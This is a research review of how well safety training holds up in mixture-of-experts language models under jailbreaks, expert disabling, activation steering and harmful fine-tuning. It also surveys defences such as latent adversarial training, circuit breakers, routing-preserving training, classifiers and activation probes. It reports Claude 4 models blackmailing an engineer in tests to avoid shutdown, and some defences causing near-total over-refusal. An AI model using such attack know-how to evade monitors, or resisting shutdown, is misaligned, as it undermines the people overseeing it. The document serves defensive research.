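Companies can make an MoE model faster by using fewer experts per token than it was trained with. *SafeStart* (Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) examined how this affects safety when nobody is trying to remove safety experts. The researchers kept roughly the top-ranked two thirds of the selected experts in nine models, then gave the models harmful requests inside a known jailbreak. Attack success rose significantly in three: from 46.6% to 65.0% in Qwen1.5-MoE, by 9.5 percentage points in OLMoE and by 6.6 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Scores on a broad test of knowledge fell by less than two points. Qwen3-30B-A3B and Moonlight became safer, and GPT-OSS-20B did not change significantly.

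Testing only Qwen1.5-MoE and OLMoE could easily suggest that MoE safety is fragile, while testing only Qwen3 and GPT-OSS-20B might suggest the opposite. The difference may have more to do with rescaling than with safety experts. When experts are removed, some models rescale the weights of the remaining ones to keep the total the same. Without rescaling, removing experts also shrinks their combined contribution. Three of the five models that don't rescale became less safe, while none of the four that do became significantly less safe.

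When Potraghloo and colleagues used all the usual experts for the prompt and the first generated token, and fewer only after that, at most 0.9 percentage points of the increase remained. So the experts seem to matter most when the model begins its answer, which fits the earlier finding that safety training acts mostly on the first words.

Researchers also count successes differently. In one of Marbut's experiments on GPT-OSS-20B, subtracting an expert's direction reduced refusals from 100% to 3%, but the model gave harmful answers to only 38% of the requests. The remaining 59% of outputs neither refused nor answered, and many were incoherent or contained stray reasoning. Someone who counted only refusals would conclude that this direction controlled nearly all of the model's safety.

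Automated judges can make the same mistake. Zhang and colleagues compared several judges with human labels for 150 answers. People considered 59% of the answers harmful, while the safety classifier Llama Guard 4 flagged 77%, partly because it counted broken or useless text. A judge that also required a minimum quality flagged 63%. In *SafeStart*, harmful answers from Qwen1.5-MoE rose by 18.4 percentage points according to an automated judge and 13.6 according to human labels. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional* (2026) cites a large audit in which judges did only slightly better than chance under typical attack conditions. Such errors matter especially in experiments on experts, because disabling or overriding experts can damage a model's ability to write sensible text.

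### Are MoE models less safe than dense ones?

If sparse routing made safety training much less effective, MoE models might answer more harmful requests than similar dense models. *PsychoSafe* (2026) compared the dense Qwen3.5-27B with the MoE Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on a standard set of harmful requests, many of them reworded or encoded. The dense model complied with 25.4% and the MoE model with 26.9%. With a different system prompt, the MoE model complied with slightly fewer requests than the dense one (17.7% compared with 19.0%). The models differed most clearly on requests written in a simple cipher, where the MoE model complied with 12.9% and the dense one with 4.7%.

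After further fine-tuning on refusals, both models complied with almost none of the requests. An older comparison, *MoE-RBench* (2024), found that adding safety examples to the training data improved MoE models more than dense ones. So output-level training appears to work about as well on MoE models as on dense ones when they are tested with ordinary harmful requests. But neither comparison disturbed the models' internals or used attacks aimed at the router, and two models from one family are a weak basis for generalising.

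It is also uncertain whether refusal is more concentrated in MoE models than in dense ones. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules* (2026) studied a related decision, whether a model follows instructions planted in its input. Changing the activations at a single position could reverse this decision in dense models, but in Qwen3-30B-A3B this worked at most 6% of the time, barely more than the 4% for a random change. The paper does not determine whether routing spreads the decision over more of the network.

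Routing is therefore a weak point in some open MoE models. People with activation access can weaken refusal by disabling a small share of the experts, and attackers with only input access can use text that shifts the routing as part of a successful jailbreak. It is less clear how much of this weakness comes from RLHF or DPO. Researchers could test this directly by disabling the same experts in one model before and after preference training and comparing how much refusal drops in each case.

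## Which training methods make safety hold when the internals are disturbed?

Developers can try to make safety more robust by training a model on better examples while still scoring only its outputs, or by including its internal states in the training objective. Better examples have made some models behave well in situations very unlike their training, but those tests used only text and didn't disturb the internals. Training on internal states has made several models harder to manipulate, but it can also make a model refuse far too often, and the protection can fail against disturbances that the training didn't include.

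### How far can better examples go?

In tests with fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mostly to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training was ordinary chat, while the scenarios let the model use tools and act on its own.

Researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured how often it misbehaved in scenarios involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

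| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Resisting them, with better ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour alone helped little, even though the examples closely resembled the tests. The advice data worked much better for its size, although in it the user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it. The quality of the advice was crucial. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, a document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and act. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

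Training on the advice data also improved the model's results in a broader set of automated audits, while training on imitations of the test scenarios did not reliably improve behavior in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such imitations, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training data.

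Another approach was to train a base model on synthetic documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and in a smaller model the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. However, the models still gave different answers when asked what they believed and what "Claude" believed, so Kutasov and colleagues think the models had not fully taken on the character.

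Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) also trained models on documents about their intended behaviour before fine-tuning them. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on first. The fine-tuning examples alone therefore didn't determine what the models learned, and in this case the difference showed in their behaviour.

AI systems can now find some of these training methods. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 search for ways to reduce ten problems, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight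 hours.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from Anthropic's interpretability team, gives a less optimistic view. It reports that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This doesn't really contradict the results above, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious approach generalised badly and that doing better took careful work on the data.

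Neither Kutasov's experiments nor Lindsey's judgement addresses what happens when someone changes a model's activations or disables some of its experts. A model could behave well in every new situation and still depend on an internal mechanism that an attacker can disable. The benefit that persisted through reinforcement learning survived a change to the weights, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it hardly resembled an attack.

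Good ethical reasoning might engage more of the network than a stock refusal, which could make it harder to disable. Nguyen and colleagues found that training on reasoning changed the refusal direction more than the other methods they compared. A useful experiment would be to apply the same steering to models trained on advice and to models trained on plain refusals, because nobody can predict the result from the models' behaviour.

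### Training a model while disturbing it

Latent adversarial training (LAT) disturbs a model's activations during training and teaches it to answer safely anyway. Several groups developed versions of it in 2024, including Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. In its basic form, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \big(-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x;\, \delta)\big)\Big]$$

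Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the right answer (a refusal, if the request is harmful), $\delta$ is a vector added to the activations, and $\epsilon$ is the limit on the size of $\delta$.

In each training step, an algorithm first holds the weights fixed and searches for the disturbance $\delta$ that makes the right answer least likely. It then holds $\delta$ fixed and adjusts the weights to make the right answer more likely again. Developers mix in ordinary requests so that the model remains useful.

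The gate model shows why this could work. If the disturbance forces the gate fully open, the loss for a refusal becomes $-\log(1-h)$, and its gradient on $h$ is $1/(1-h)$. When $h$ is 0.9, the gradient is 10, compared with only 0.01 in ordinary training with the gate at 0.99. LAT can therefore provide a large gradient for repairing the harmful path even if the gate works almost perfectly in normal use.

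LAT might also just strengthen the gate, so that an attack needs a larger disturbance but the model still tends to give harmful answers when the gate fails. At $g=0.99$, the log-odds of the gate catching a request are about 4.6. Suppose the largest disturbance allowed in training lowers them by 3, which reduces $g$ to 0.83. Training could respond by raising the normal log-odds to 7.6, which keeps $g$ at 0.99 under that disturbance but leaves $h$, the chance of a harmful answer when the gate misses a request, at 0.9. An attacker who can lower the log-odds by 8 would then get harmful answers 54% of the time.

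LAT still scores only the model's answers, but it scores them in internal states that no training prompt produces, so training covers activations as well as texts. As with texts, it covers only some of the possible activations, which may be why steering still worked so well on the hardened Llama-3-8B that Mishra and colleagues tested.

### What does this robustness cost?

*Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) compares LAT with two related methods, CAT and LPA. CAT disturbs the vectors that represent the input tokens. LPA, the method the paper introduces, applies LAT to statements about personality instead of harmful requests. The model learns to agree with statements such as "I choose words with care" and to disagree with malicious ones, even when a disturbance pushes it the other way. LPA uses 66 statements, while LAT uses about 150,000 harmless examples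 and 4,500 harmful ones.

The table shows the models' average attack success rates over plain harmful requests and five kinds of jailbreak. It also shows their scores on ordinary harmless requests and school mathematics.

| Model and training | Attack success | Harmless requests | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 21% | 99% | 75% |
| Llama-3-8B, LAT | 1% | 92% | 46% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 8% | 92% | 68% |
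| Llama-3-8B, LPA | 2% | 99% | 74% |
| Llama-2-7B, original | 17% | 78% | 24% |
| Llama-2-7B, LAT | 0% | 13% | 8% |
| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 19% | 67% | 22% |
| Llama-2-7B, LPA | 14% | 79% | 24% |

LAT stopped nearly all of the attacks, but it left Llama-2 of little use for ordinary tasks. LPA reduced usefulness much less and protected Llama-3 well, but it barely protected Llama-2. A stronger version of LPA reduced attack success further on Llama-2, but the model's score on harmless requests fell to 60%.

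Over-refusal is a bigger problem than the table suggests. On a test of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the model trained with LAT refused 99.6% of the time and the model trained with LPA refused 97.3%. Both refused almost everything, though Le and colleagues describe LPA's lower rate as better calibration. The comparison leaves out the original model, so it doesn't show how much of the over-refusal came from the training.

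LPA's benefit carried over from personality statements to harmful requests the model had never seen. Across six other sets of such requests, the failure rate of Llama-3 fell from 6.9% to 2.6%. Le and colleagues then tested whether the content of the statements mattered by reversing the answers, so that the model learned to agree with the malicious ones. One kind of jailbreak then succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 26% for the original model and 6% after normal LPA. Another kind still succeeded less often than against the original model, so the disturbance may have helped a little regardless of the content.

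Training disturbed the models' activations, but every attack in this comparison was a text input, so the low attack success rates don't measure how well the models would withstand steering.

### Moving the harmful representations

Zou, Phan and colleagues took a more direct approach in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024). Their loss contains no answer probabilities at all. It compares the activations of the model in training, $\mathbf{h}$, with those of a frozen copy, $\mathbf{h}_{\text{old}}$:

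$$\mathcal{L} = c_s\,\max\big(0,\ \cos(\mathbf{h}_{\text{old}}(x_s),\, \mathbf{h}(x_s))\big) \;+\; c_r\,\big\|\mathbf{h}_{\text{old}}(x_r) - \mathbf{h}(x_r)\big\|$$

The texts $x_s$ contain harmful answers, and the texts $x_r$ are ordinary conversations and refusals. The left-hand term starts near 1 because the two models are almost identical at first, and it reaches zero once the activations on $x_s$ are perpendicular to the old ones. The right-hand term keeps the activations on $x_r$ close to the old ones. During training, $c_s$ falls and $c_r$ rises, so the emphasis moves from changing the activations on harmful text to preserving the others.

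In the gate model, circuit breakers target the harmful path and leave the gate alone. If a jailbreak gets past the refusal, the model should still be unable to continue, because the activations that used to produce the harmful answer now point elsewhere. The model often breaks off or writes nonsense instead of refusing politely. That is safe enough, but unhelpful to a user whose harmless request triggers the mechanism by mistake.

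The original tests included changes to the model's internals. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an attack on the activations succeeded 91.2% of the time before the training and 8.7% afterwards. The success rate of an attack that changed the vectors of the input tokens fell from 80.4% to 9.6%, but Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, soon raised this rate to 100% with a few simple changes to the attack.

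Attacks on input vectors require more than the ability to submit inputs, so a customer of a closed model couldn't use them. But the episode shows why adaptive attacks matter, since the training had made one version of an attack fail without making the model robust to that kind of attack in general. The loss also requires only that the new activations differ from the old ones, and later layers may still be able to produce a harmful answer from some different activations.

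### Keeping the routing in place

Mixture-of-experts models offer more obvious targets for training, because developers can observe which experts the router selects. *Defending MoE LLMs Against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2025) introduces SafeMoE, a method intended to keep a safety-trained model safe when somebody fine-tunes it for a new task.

Kim and colleagues first measured what they call safety routing drift, the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' distributions over experts at the last token of a harmful request. In three models, the drift and the share of harmful answers rose together during fine-tuning, even when the training data were harmless. Both tend to grow with more training, so this correlation alone doesn't show that the drift causes the harmful answers.

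SafeMoE adds the drift to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \mathbb{E}_{x,\,l}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathbf{p}^{(l)}_{\text{aligned}}(x)\,\|\,\mathbf{p}^{(l)}(x)\big), \qquad \mathbf{p} = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{r}/\tau)$$

The average is over 100 harmful requests and all layers $l$, and $\mathbf{r}$ is the router's scores. A low temperature $\tau$ focuses the penalty on the highest-ranked experts. If two experts' scores differ by 1, the higher one gets 2.7 times as much probability with $\tau = 1$ and 7.4 times with $\tau = 0.5$. To save computation, SafeMoE records the original routing once, then alternates between ordinary fine-tuning and occasional steps that restore the routing.

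In one test, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned three smaller models to summarise conversations, with 500 harmful examples mixed into 5,000 ordinary ones. Without protection, the models answered 49% to 70% of harmful requests. With SafeMoE they answered 0% to 5%, and with the best of four competing defences, 11% to 25%. SafeMoE did less well when OLMoE was fine-tuned to write database queries instead, as the model still answered 17% of harmful requests.

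They also fine-tuned five larger models on 500 purely harmful examples. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model answered.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2% | 84% | 7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1% | 67% | 4% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2% | 83% | 2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7% | 79% | 3% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 7% | 78% | 8% |

Mixtral-8x22B, with 141 billion parameters, is considerably larger than most models studied in this field. The models mostly kept their general ability. GPT-OSS-20B's score on a knowledge test fell from 85.4% to 79.6% with SafeMoE and to 77.5% without it. These scores don't show whether the protected models refuse more harmless requests.

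SafeMoE's results are strong, but they don't prove that safety depends on routing. The router's scores are a linear function of the residual stream, so if the router's weights hardly change, keeping its distribution the same also keeps part of the residual stream the same. In OLMoE, which has 64 experts per layer, this could fix up to 63 directions in every layer. SafeMoE might therefore work partly by preserving the model's internal response to harmful requests, including some of its refusal signal, regardless of which experts run.

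This may also explain an apparent conflict with *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, where forcing the original routing on a retrained OLMoE made it less safe. In both cases, the model was safest when it kept the routing under which its experts had learned to refuse.

SafeMoE suits a company that offers fine-tuning as a service, but not a model whose weights anyone can download. The same is true of the loss that Qi and colleagues used to protect the first tokens of an answer. Customers could also try to design examples that keep SafeMoE's routing intact while changing what the experts do, and tests that use fixed mixtures of harmful and ordinary examples don't cover such an attack.

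### Spreading safety over more experts

If a mixture-of-experts model's safety depends mostly on a few experts, an attacker can easily undermine it by disabling them. *MESA* therefore distributes safety across more experts. It argues that ordinary alignment training does this poorly because it changes every expert in the same generic way and may create new, unaligned routes.

MESA first selects which experts should take on more of the safety work, favoring those between the most heavily used and the dormant. Experts that already handle most safety-related text need little rerouting but have little spare capacity. Dormant experts have plenty, but using them would require large routing changes, and small changes to their weights can break them.

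It then adjusts the router with a technique called optimal transport, which looks for the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. A KL penalty keeps the new routing close to that of a reference model. If we leave out limits on how much each expert can take on, such an objective has the same kind of solution as RLHF, with experts in place of answers:

$$p(e \mid x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(e \mid x)\; e^{-C_e/\lambda}$$

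Here $C_e$ is the cost of using expert $e$, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. If an expert starts with 4% of the routing probability, its cost is 1 lower than the others', and $\lambda$ is 0.5, its share rises to about 24%. An expert that starts with almost no probability would still rarely be used unless its cost were extremely low.

The most relevant result comes from a DeepSeek model under an attack that directly manipulates its routing. The attack succeeded 22.7% of the time after training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores whole answers, 15.4% of the time with SafeX, a competing method for mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, and never with MESA. This is one of the few direct comparisons between output-level training and a method that targets a model's structure under the same disturbance. The model trained with MESA also kept more of its safety than the base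 model and the SafeX model when the experimenters disabled the top five or ten safety experts.

These tests require access to the model's activations. An attacker who had that access and knew about MESA could try to remove the experts' combined refusal signal from the residual stream instead of disabling the experts one by one.

### Training the experts that always run

*SEAL* avoids the router by training only the shared experts, which process every token. It uses the ordinary DPO loss on 41,251 pairs of safe and unsafe answers, and changes at most 0.25% of a model's parameters through small added matrices. Although SEAL limits which parameters change, it is still output-level training because it sets no target for the activations.

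According to He and colleagues' formula, shared experts should also learn faster than experts that the router selects only occasionally. SEAL++, a version that applies DPO to the shared experts, reduced the share of harmful requests that Qwen1.5-MoE answered from 27.5% to 13.1%. Training about the same number of parameters in routed experts reduced it only to 22.2%.

The next table shows attack success rates for plain harmful requests on the undisturbed model, the model with safety-linked neurons in its routed experts disabled, and the model after fine-tuning on 300 harmful examples. Each cell gives the rate for the original chat model first, then the rate with SEAL.

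| Model | Undisturbed | Routed neurons disabled | After harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE (14B) | 27.5% → 15.6% | 39.4% → 14.8% | 86.9% → 74.3% |
| DeepSeekMoE (16B) | 61.3% → 8.5% | 74.2% → 13.8% | 94.1% → 86.5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash (30B) | 20.7% → 2.4% | 48.0% → 25.5% | 77.8% → 48.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.8% → 1.1% | 5.9% → 13.2% | 53.2% → 47.1% |

In three of the models, SEAL clearly helped even when the attacker targeted the experts SEAL had not changed. The largest gains were in DeepSeekMoE, which answered most harmful requests before SEAL, so part of the benefit may come from adding safety training to a weakly aligned model. A comparison with DPO on all the weights, using the same data, would show how much the choice of shared experts matters.

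SEAL made the undisturbed Qwen3.5 safer, but disabling neurons in the routed experts then led to more than twice as many harmful answers as in the original model. With these neurons disabled, the jailbreak rate was also higher after training, at 49.1% compared with 38.2% in the original. This is close to the risk illustrated by the gate model, where the trained model looks safer than the original in an ordinary test but is less safe when its internals are disturbed. The researchers suspect that the training changed the routing or the activations and so weakened the existing protection in the routed experts. Qwen3.5's shared experts are also very small, with 512 neurons per layer compared with 5,632 in Qwen1.5-MoE.

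This one example shows that training can make a model's behaviour safer while making its internals less robust to disturbance. It doesn't show that DPO usually has this effect, especially since SEAL confines DPO to a small part of the network.

SEAL++ tries to protect the neurons in the shared experts that already respond to harmful requests. It adds a penalty on changes that involve these neurons:

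$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \big\|\Delta W_m\, S_m\big\|^2$$

The sum is over the $M$ shared experts, $\Delta W_m$ is the change to an expert's weights, and $S_m$ selects the protected neurons' columns. In most tests this made little difference. After harmful fine-tuning, it helped Qwen3.5 (33.8%, compared with 47.1% for SEAL) but made GLM worse (58.5%, compared with 48.9%).

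Training both shared and routed experts looks more promising. When the researchers did this in Qwen1.5-MoE, the attack success rate was 4.8% with neurons in both kinds of expert disabled, compared with 16.6% for SEAL++. The abstract presents the 4.8% as the result of adding SEAL to a router-level defence, but it comes from training the two kinds of expert together. The researchers leave tests with router defences to future work.

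General ability fell very little, with the average score on five knowledge and reasoning benchmarks dropping by at most 1.4 percentage points. These benchmarks don't measure over-refusal. SEAL protected much less against jailbreaks than against plain requests, and between 24% and 58% of jailbreaks still worked on the four undisturbed models.

The tests included an adaptive attacker who knows which experts SEAL protects and can avoid them, but not one who studies how the defence works and designs a new attack to defeat it.

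### What has no method shown yet?

No method has been shown to make a large model resist an adaptive attack on its activations without also making it refuse many more harmless requests. LAT and circuit breakers come closest to addressing arbitrary changes to activations, but stronger or different attacks have broken both, and the evidence for them comes mainly from dense models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The MoE methods protect more narrowly, against some attacks on experts or routing. SafeMoE's results on a model with 141 billion parameters cover harmful fine-tuning, not steering.

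Lasting protection against an attacker who has the weights looks even harder. After fine-tuning on 300 harmful examples, all four SEAL models answered nearly half or more of the harmful requests. SafeMoE protects a model only if whoever fine-tunes it chooses to use the method. Training a model to recover from harmful openings doesn't help either, since the attacker can train that behaviour away.

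The most useful experiment would train several copies of the same large model on the same data, one with ordinary DPO and the others with methods that target internals, until all of them refused equally often in ordinary tests. Researchers would then disturb each copy's internals with gradually larger changes, searching anew each time for the most damaging one, and measure how often the copy gave coherent harmful answers. If the copies trained with methods that target internals withstood much larger changes while refusing harmless requests at the same rate as the DPO copy, this would be strong evidence that the training objective matters, and not just the amount of safety training.

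## Who can reach a model's internals, and what protects it when alignment training fails?

Customers of a closed model can usually only send it text, while anyone who downloads an open model can also steer its activations, disable its experts or retrain it until it stops refusing. A defence that is useful in a closed model can therefore be nearly useless in an open one.

| Who | What they can do | Weaknesses within reach |
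|---|---|---|
| User of a closed model | Send text | Gaps in training coverage, such as rare languages and unusual formats |
| User of a closed product based on an open model | Send text, after studying the public model | The same gaps, and text designed with knowledge of the internals |
| Customer of a fine-tuning service | Send text and training examples | Gaps in coverage, and the loss of refusals through fine-tuning |
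| Anyone with the weights | Change text, activations and parameters | All of these, plus steering and disabling experts |

Users of a closed product based on an open model can run the public version on their own hardware, study its routing and refusal signals, and write an attack prompt that might also work on the product. *RouteHijack* prepared its attacks this way, using the weights of the target or a closely related model. How well these attacks transfer probably depends on how much the company has retrained its version. Mukherjee and colleagues found that preference training can leave most weights unchanged, so a lightly retrained product may stay close to the public version. But SEAL's small changes to Qwen3.5 showed that similar weights don't guarantee similar weaknesses.

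### Why evaluators tamper with models

Testers who only send prompts can find harmful behaviour but can't rule it out, because there are far too many prompts to try. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) proposes that testers also change the model's activations or weights. For open models, and for closed ones that might leak or that customers can fine-tune, this tests something attackers could do. For other closed models it is a stress test, similar to designing a building for several times the expected load.

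Che and colleagues tested 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had gone through "unlearning", training meant to remove knowledge and not just make the model refuse. Here, that knowledge was biology with both peaceful and dangerous uses. They tried five attacks that use only text and six that tamper with the model, and measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions where guessing scores 25%. The table shows the original model and four of the eight unlearning methods.

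| Training | No attack | Best text attack | Best tampering attack | Writing quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Representation rerouting, the method behind circuit breakers, appeared to remove nearly all of the knowledge when judged by text attacks alone, but tampering brought most of it back. Only TAR resisted tampering well, and that model could hardly write fluent text. With every method that preserved general ability, at most 16 steps of fine-tuning recovered more than 30 percentage points. A single step recovered more than 25 points with six of the eight methods.

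Testing a model with fine-tuning attacks also usually overestimates the danger from text attacks. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best text attack on 64 of the 65 models. It did at least as well as a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, on 60 of them.

If fine-tuning breaks nearly every model, the overestimate it gives isn't much help in comparing them. Milder forms of tampering were more informative. Models that lost their protection when Che and colleagues deleted some weights, or fine-tuned them on harmless encyclopedia articles, also tended to be vulnerable to text attacks, including the private one. Che and colleagues then predicted each model's worst result under text attacks from its results under four other attacks. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 when they used only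 text attacks and 0.83 when they could include tampering. That raises the share of variance explained from about 59% to 69%, a useful but modest gain. The 65 models are mostly successive snapshots of eight training runs on one small model, so they are far from independent.

The evidence is weaker for refusal, which RLHF and DPO usually target. In nine versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, most of them trained to refuse, fine-tuning attacks again tended to succeed more than text attacks, but Che and colleagues found no clear correlation between tampering and their main text attacks. Nine models are too few to establish whether the two are related, so Mishra and colleagues' warning that successful steering doesn't show what users can do with text still applies. Tampering results are therefore good evidence about open models but only weak evidence about closed ones.

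*TamperBench* (2026) has since combined many tampering attacks and defences in one toolkit, which measures general ability as well as harmfulness.

Sometimes evaluators don't need to tamper with a model. The UK institute and its American counterpart tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. But TechInformed reports that the evaluators had switched off the closed American models' system-level safeguards, which are on in the public versions. The comparison therefore shows what the models can do, not how much help an ordinary user could get from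 them.

### Classifiers around the model

Many of these system-level safeguards are classifiers, separate models that read a conversation and block it if it looks dangerous. They don't depend on the main model refusing, so if a jailbreak gets past its preference training, a classifier can still catch the request or the answer.

Anthropic's original design, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier to check the prompt and another to check the answer. It increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers could make the prompt and the answer each look harmless on its own, so it switched to a classifier that checks the answer together with the prompt. To reduce compute, it added a first classifier that uses less compute, screens all traffic and passes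 on only suspicious conversations. In the final version, a linear probe on the main model's activations does this screening.

People tried to get each system to answer questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Relative computing cost | Normal traffic refused |
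|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Activation probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large. The improvement in robustness is less certain, because even at the oldest system's rate, testers would be expected to find only about four vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one could be luck. Still, about 1,736 hours of attempts produced no single jailbreak that answered all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. That is strong protection for a narrow set of topics. Experts working outside the main test did find such jailbreaks for the two-classifier cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort.

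In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). When safeguards on Fable 5, the public version, flag a query, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and some of the flagged queries were harmless. Mythos 5, which has some of the safeguards lifted, went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems.

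An operator can also improve a classifier after release. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that by July, a new classifier in Fable 5 was blocking over 99% of attempts with a jailbreak that had led to US export controls. This figure covers only one known technique, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier would block a new one. For the next version, Anthropic reports no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity in its *System Card* (2026), but expects the classifiers to keep blocking some legitimate work.

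Fable and Mythos were still the same underlying model in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Much of what makes Fable safer is therefore outside the weights, and a thief who stole them would get a model without these safeguards. The same limit applies to any open model, because whoever runs it can leave out any classifier its developer publishes with it.

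### Monitors that read activations

Models often represent a request as harmful even when the signal that triggers refusal is too weak to make them refuse. Defenders can use this by monitoring activations with a probe that reads the harmfulness signal directly. The probe needs very little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations.

Cunningham and colleagues' probe gives each token a score from the activations of all layers. In training, they average it over the last $M = 16$ tokens, so that one odd token doesn't trigger an alarm:

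$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}\big(\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\psi}_{t-k} + b\big)$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\psi}_t$ contains the activations at token $t$, and training adjusts $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$. Each label applies to a whole conversation, but a harmful conversation may begin innocently. An ordinary loss would train the probe to flag innocent openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each position in proportion to $e^{\bar z_t}$. A position with a score of 3 counts about 148 times as much as one with a score of −2, so treating the opening as harmless adds little to the loss.

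In a trial on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of conversations to the larger classifier. For these conversations, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The system refused 0.05% of traffic, so the second stage cleared roughly 99% of the conversations the probe had flagged. The combination works better than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

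Google DeepMind has deployed probes in Gemini, and its researchers are more cautious about them. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. One reason is that averaging scores over the whole text can hide a short harmful passage. If 100 tokens in a document of 10,000 score 5 and the rest score −1, the average is −0.94. Taking the highest score instead gives 5, but makes false alarms from single tokens more likely. One of their better designs takes the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens.

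The best probes performed about as well as a large language model used as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to such a model reduced errors further. But Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

This result seems much worse than Anthropic's, but the tests differed. Kramár and colleagues monitored only the prompt, while Anthropic's system also monitors the answer as the model writes it. The cyber domain is also harder, because requests for help with an attack can look almost the same as ordinary security work. Probes seem reasonable as a first check that takes little compute, but not as the only defense. They also work only if whoever runs the model uses them, so they protect an open model no better than external classifiers do.

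### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Removing dangerous material from the training data keeps a model from learning it. In the gate model, this makes $h$, the chance of a harmful answer once a request gets past the gate, low from the start, so an attacker gains little by forcing the gate open. Unlike a classifier, this protection is in the weights and is copied with them.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text about dangerous biology. Their filter flagged documents with at least two suspicious terms. One version removed all flagged documents, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In another, a small classifier checked the flagged documents during the last phase of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed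 for training, and the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests.

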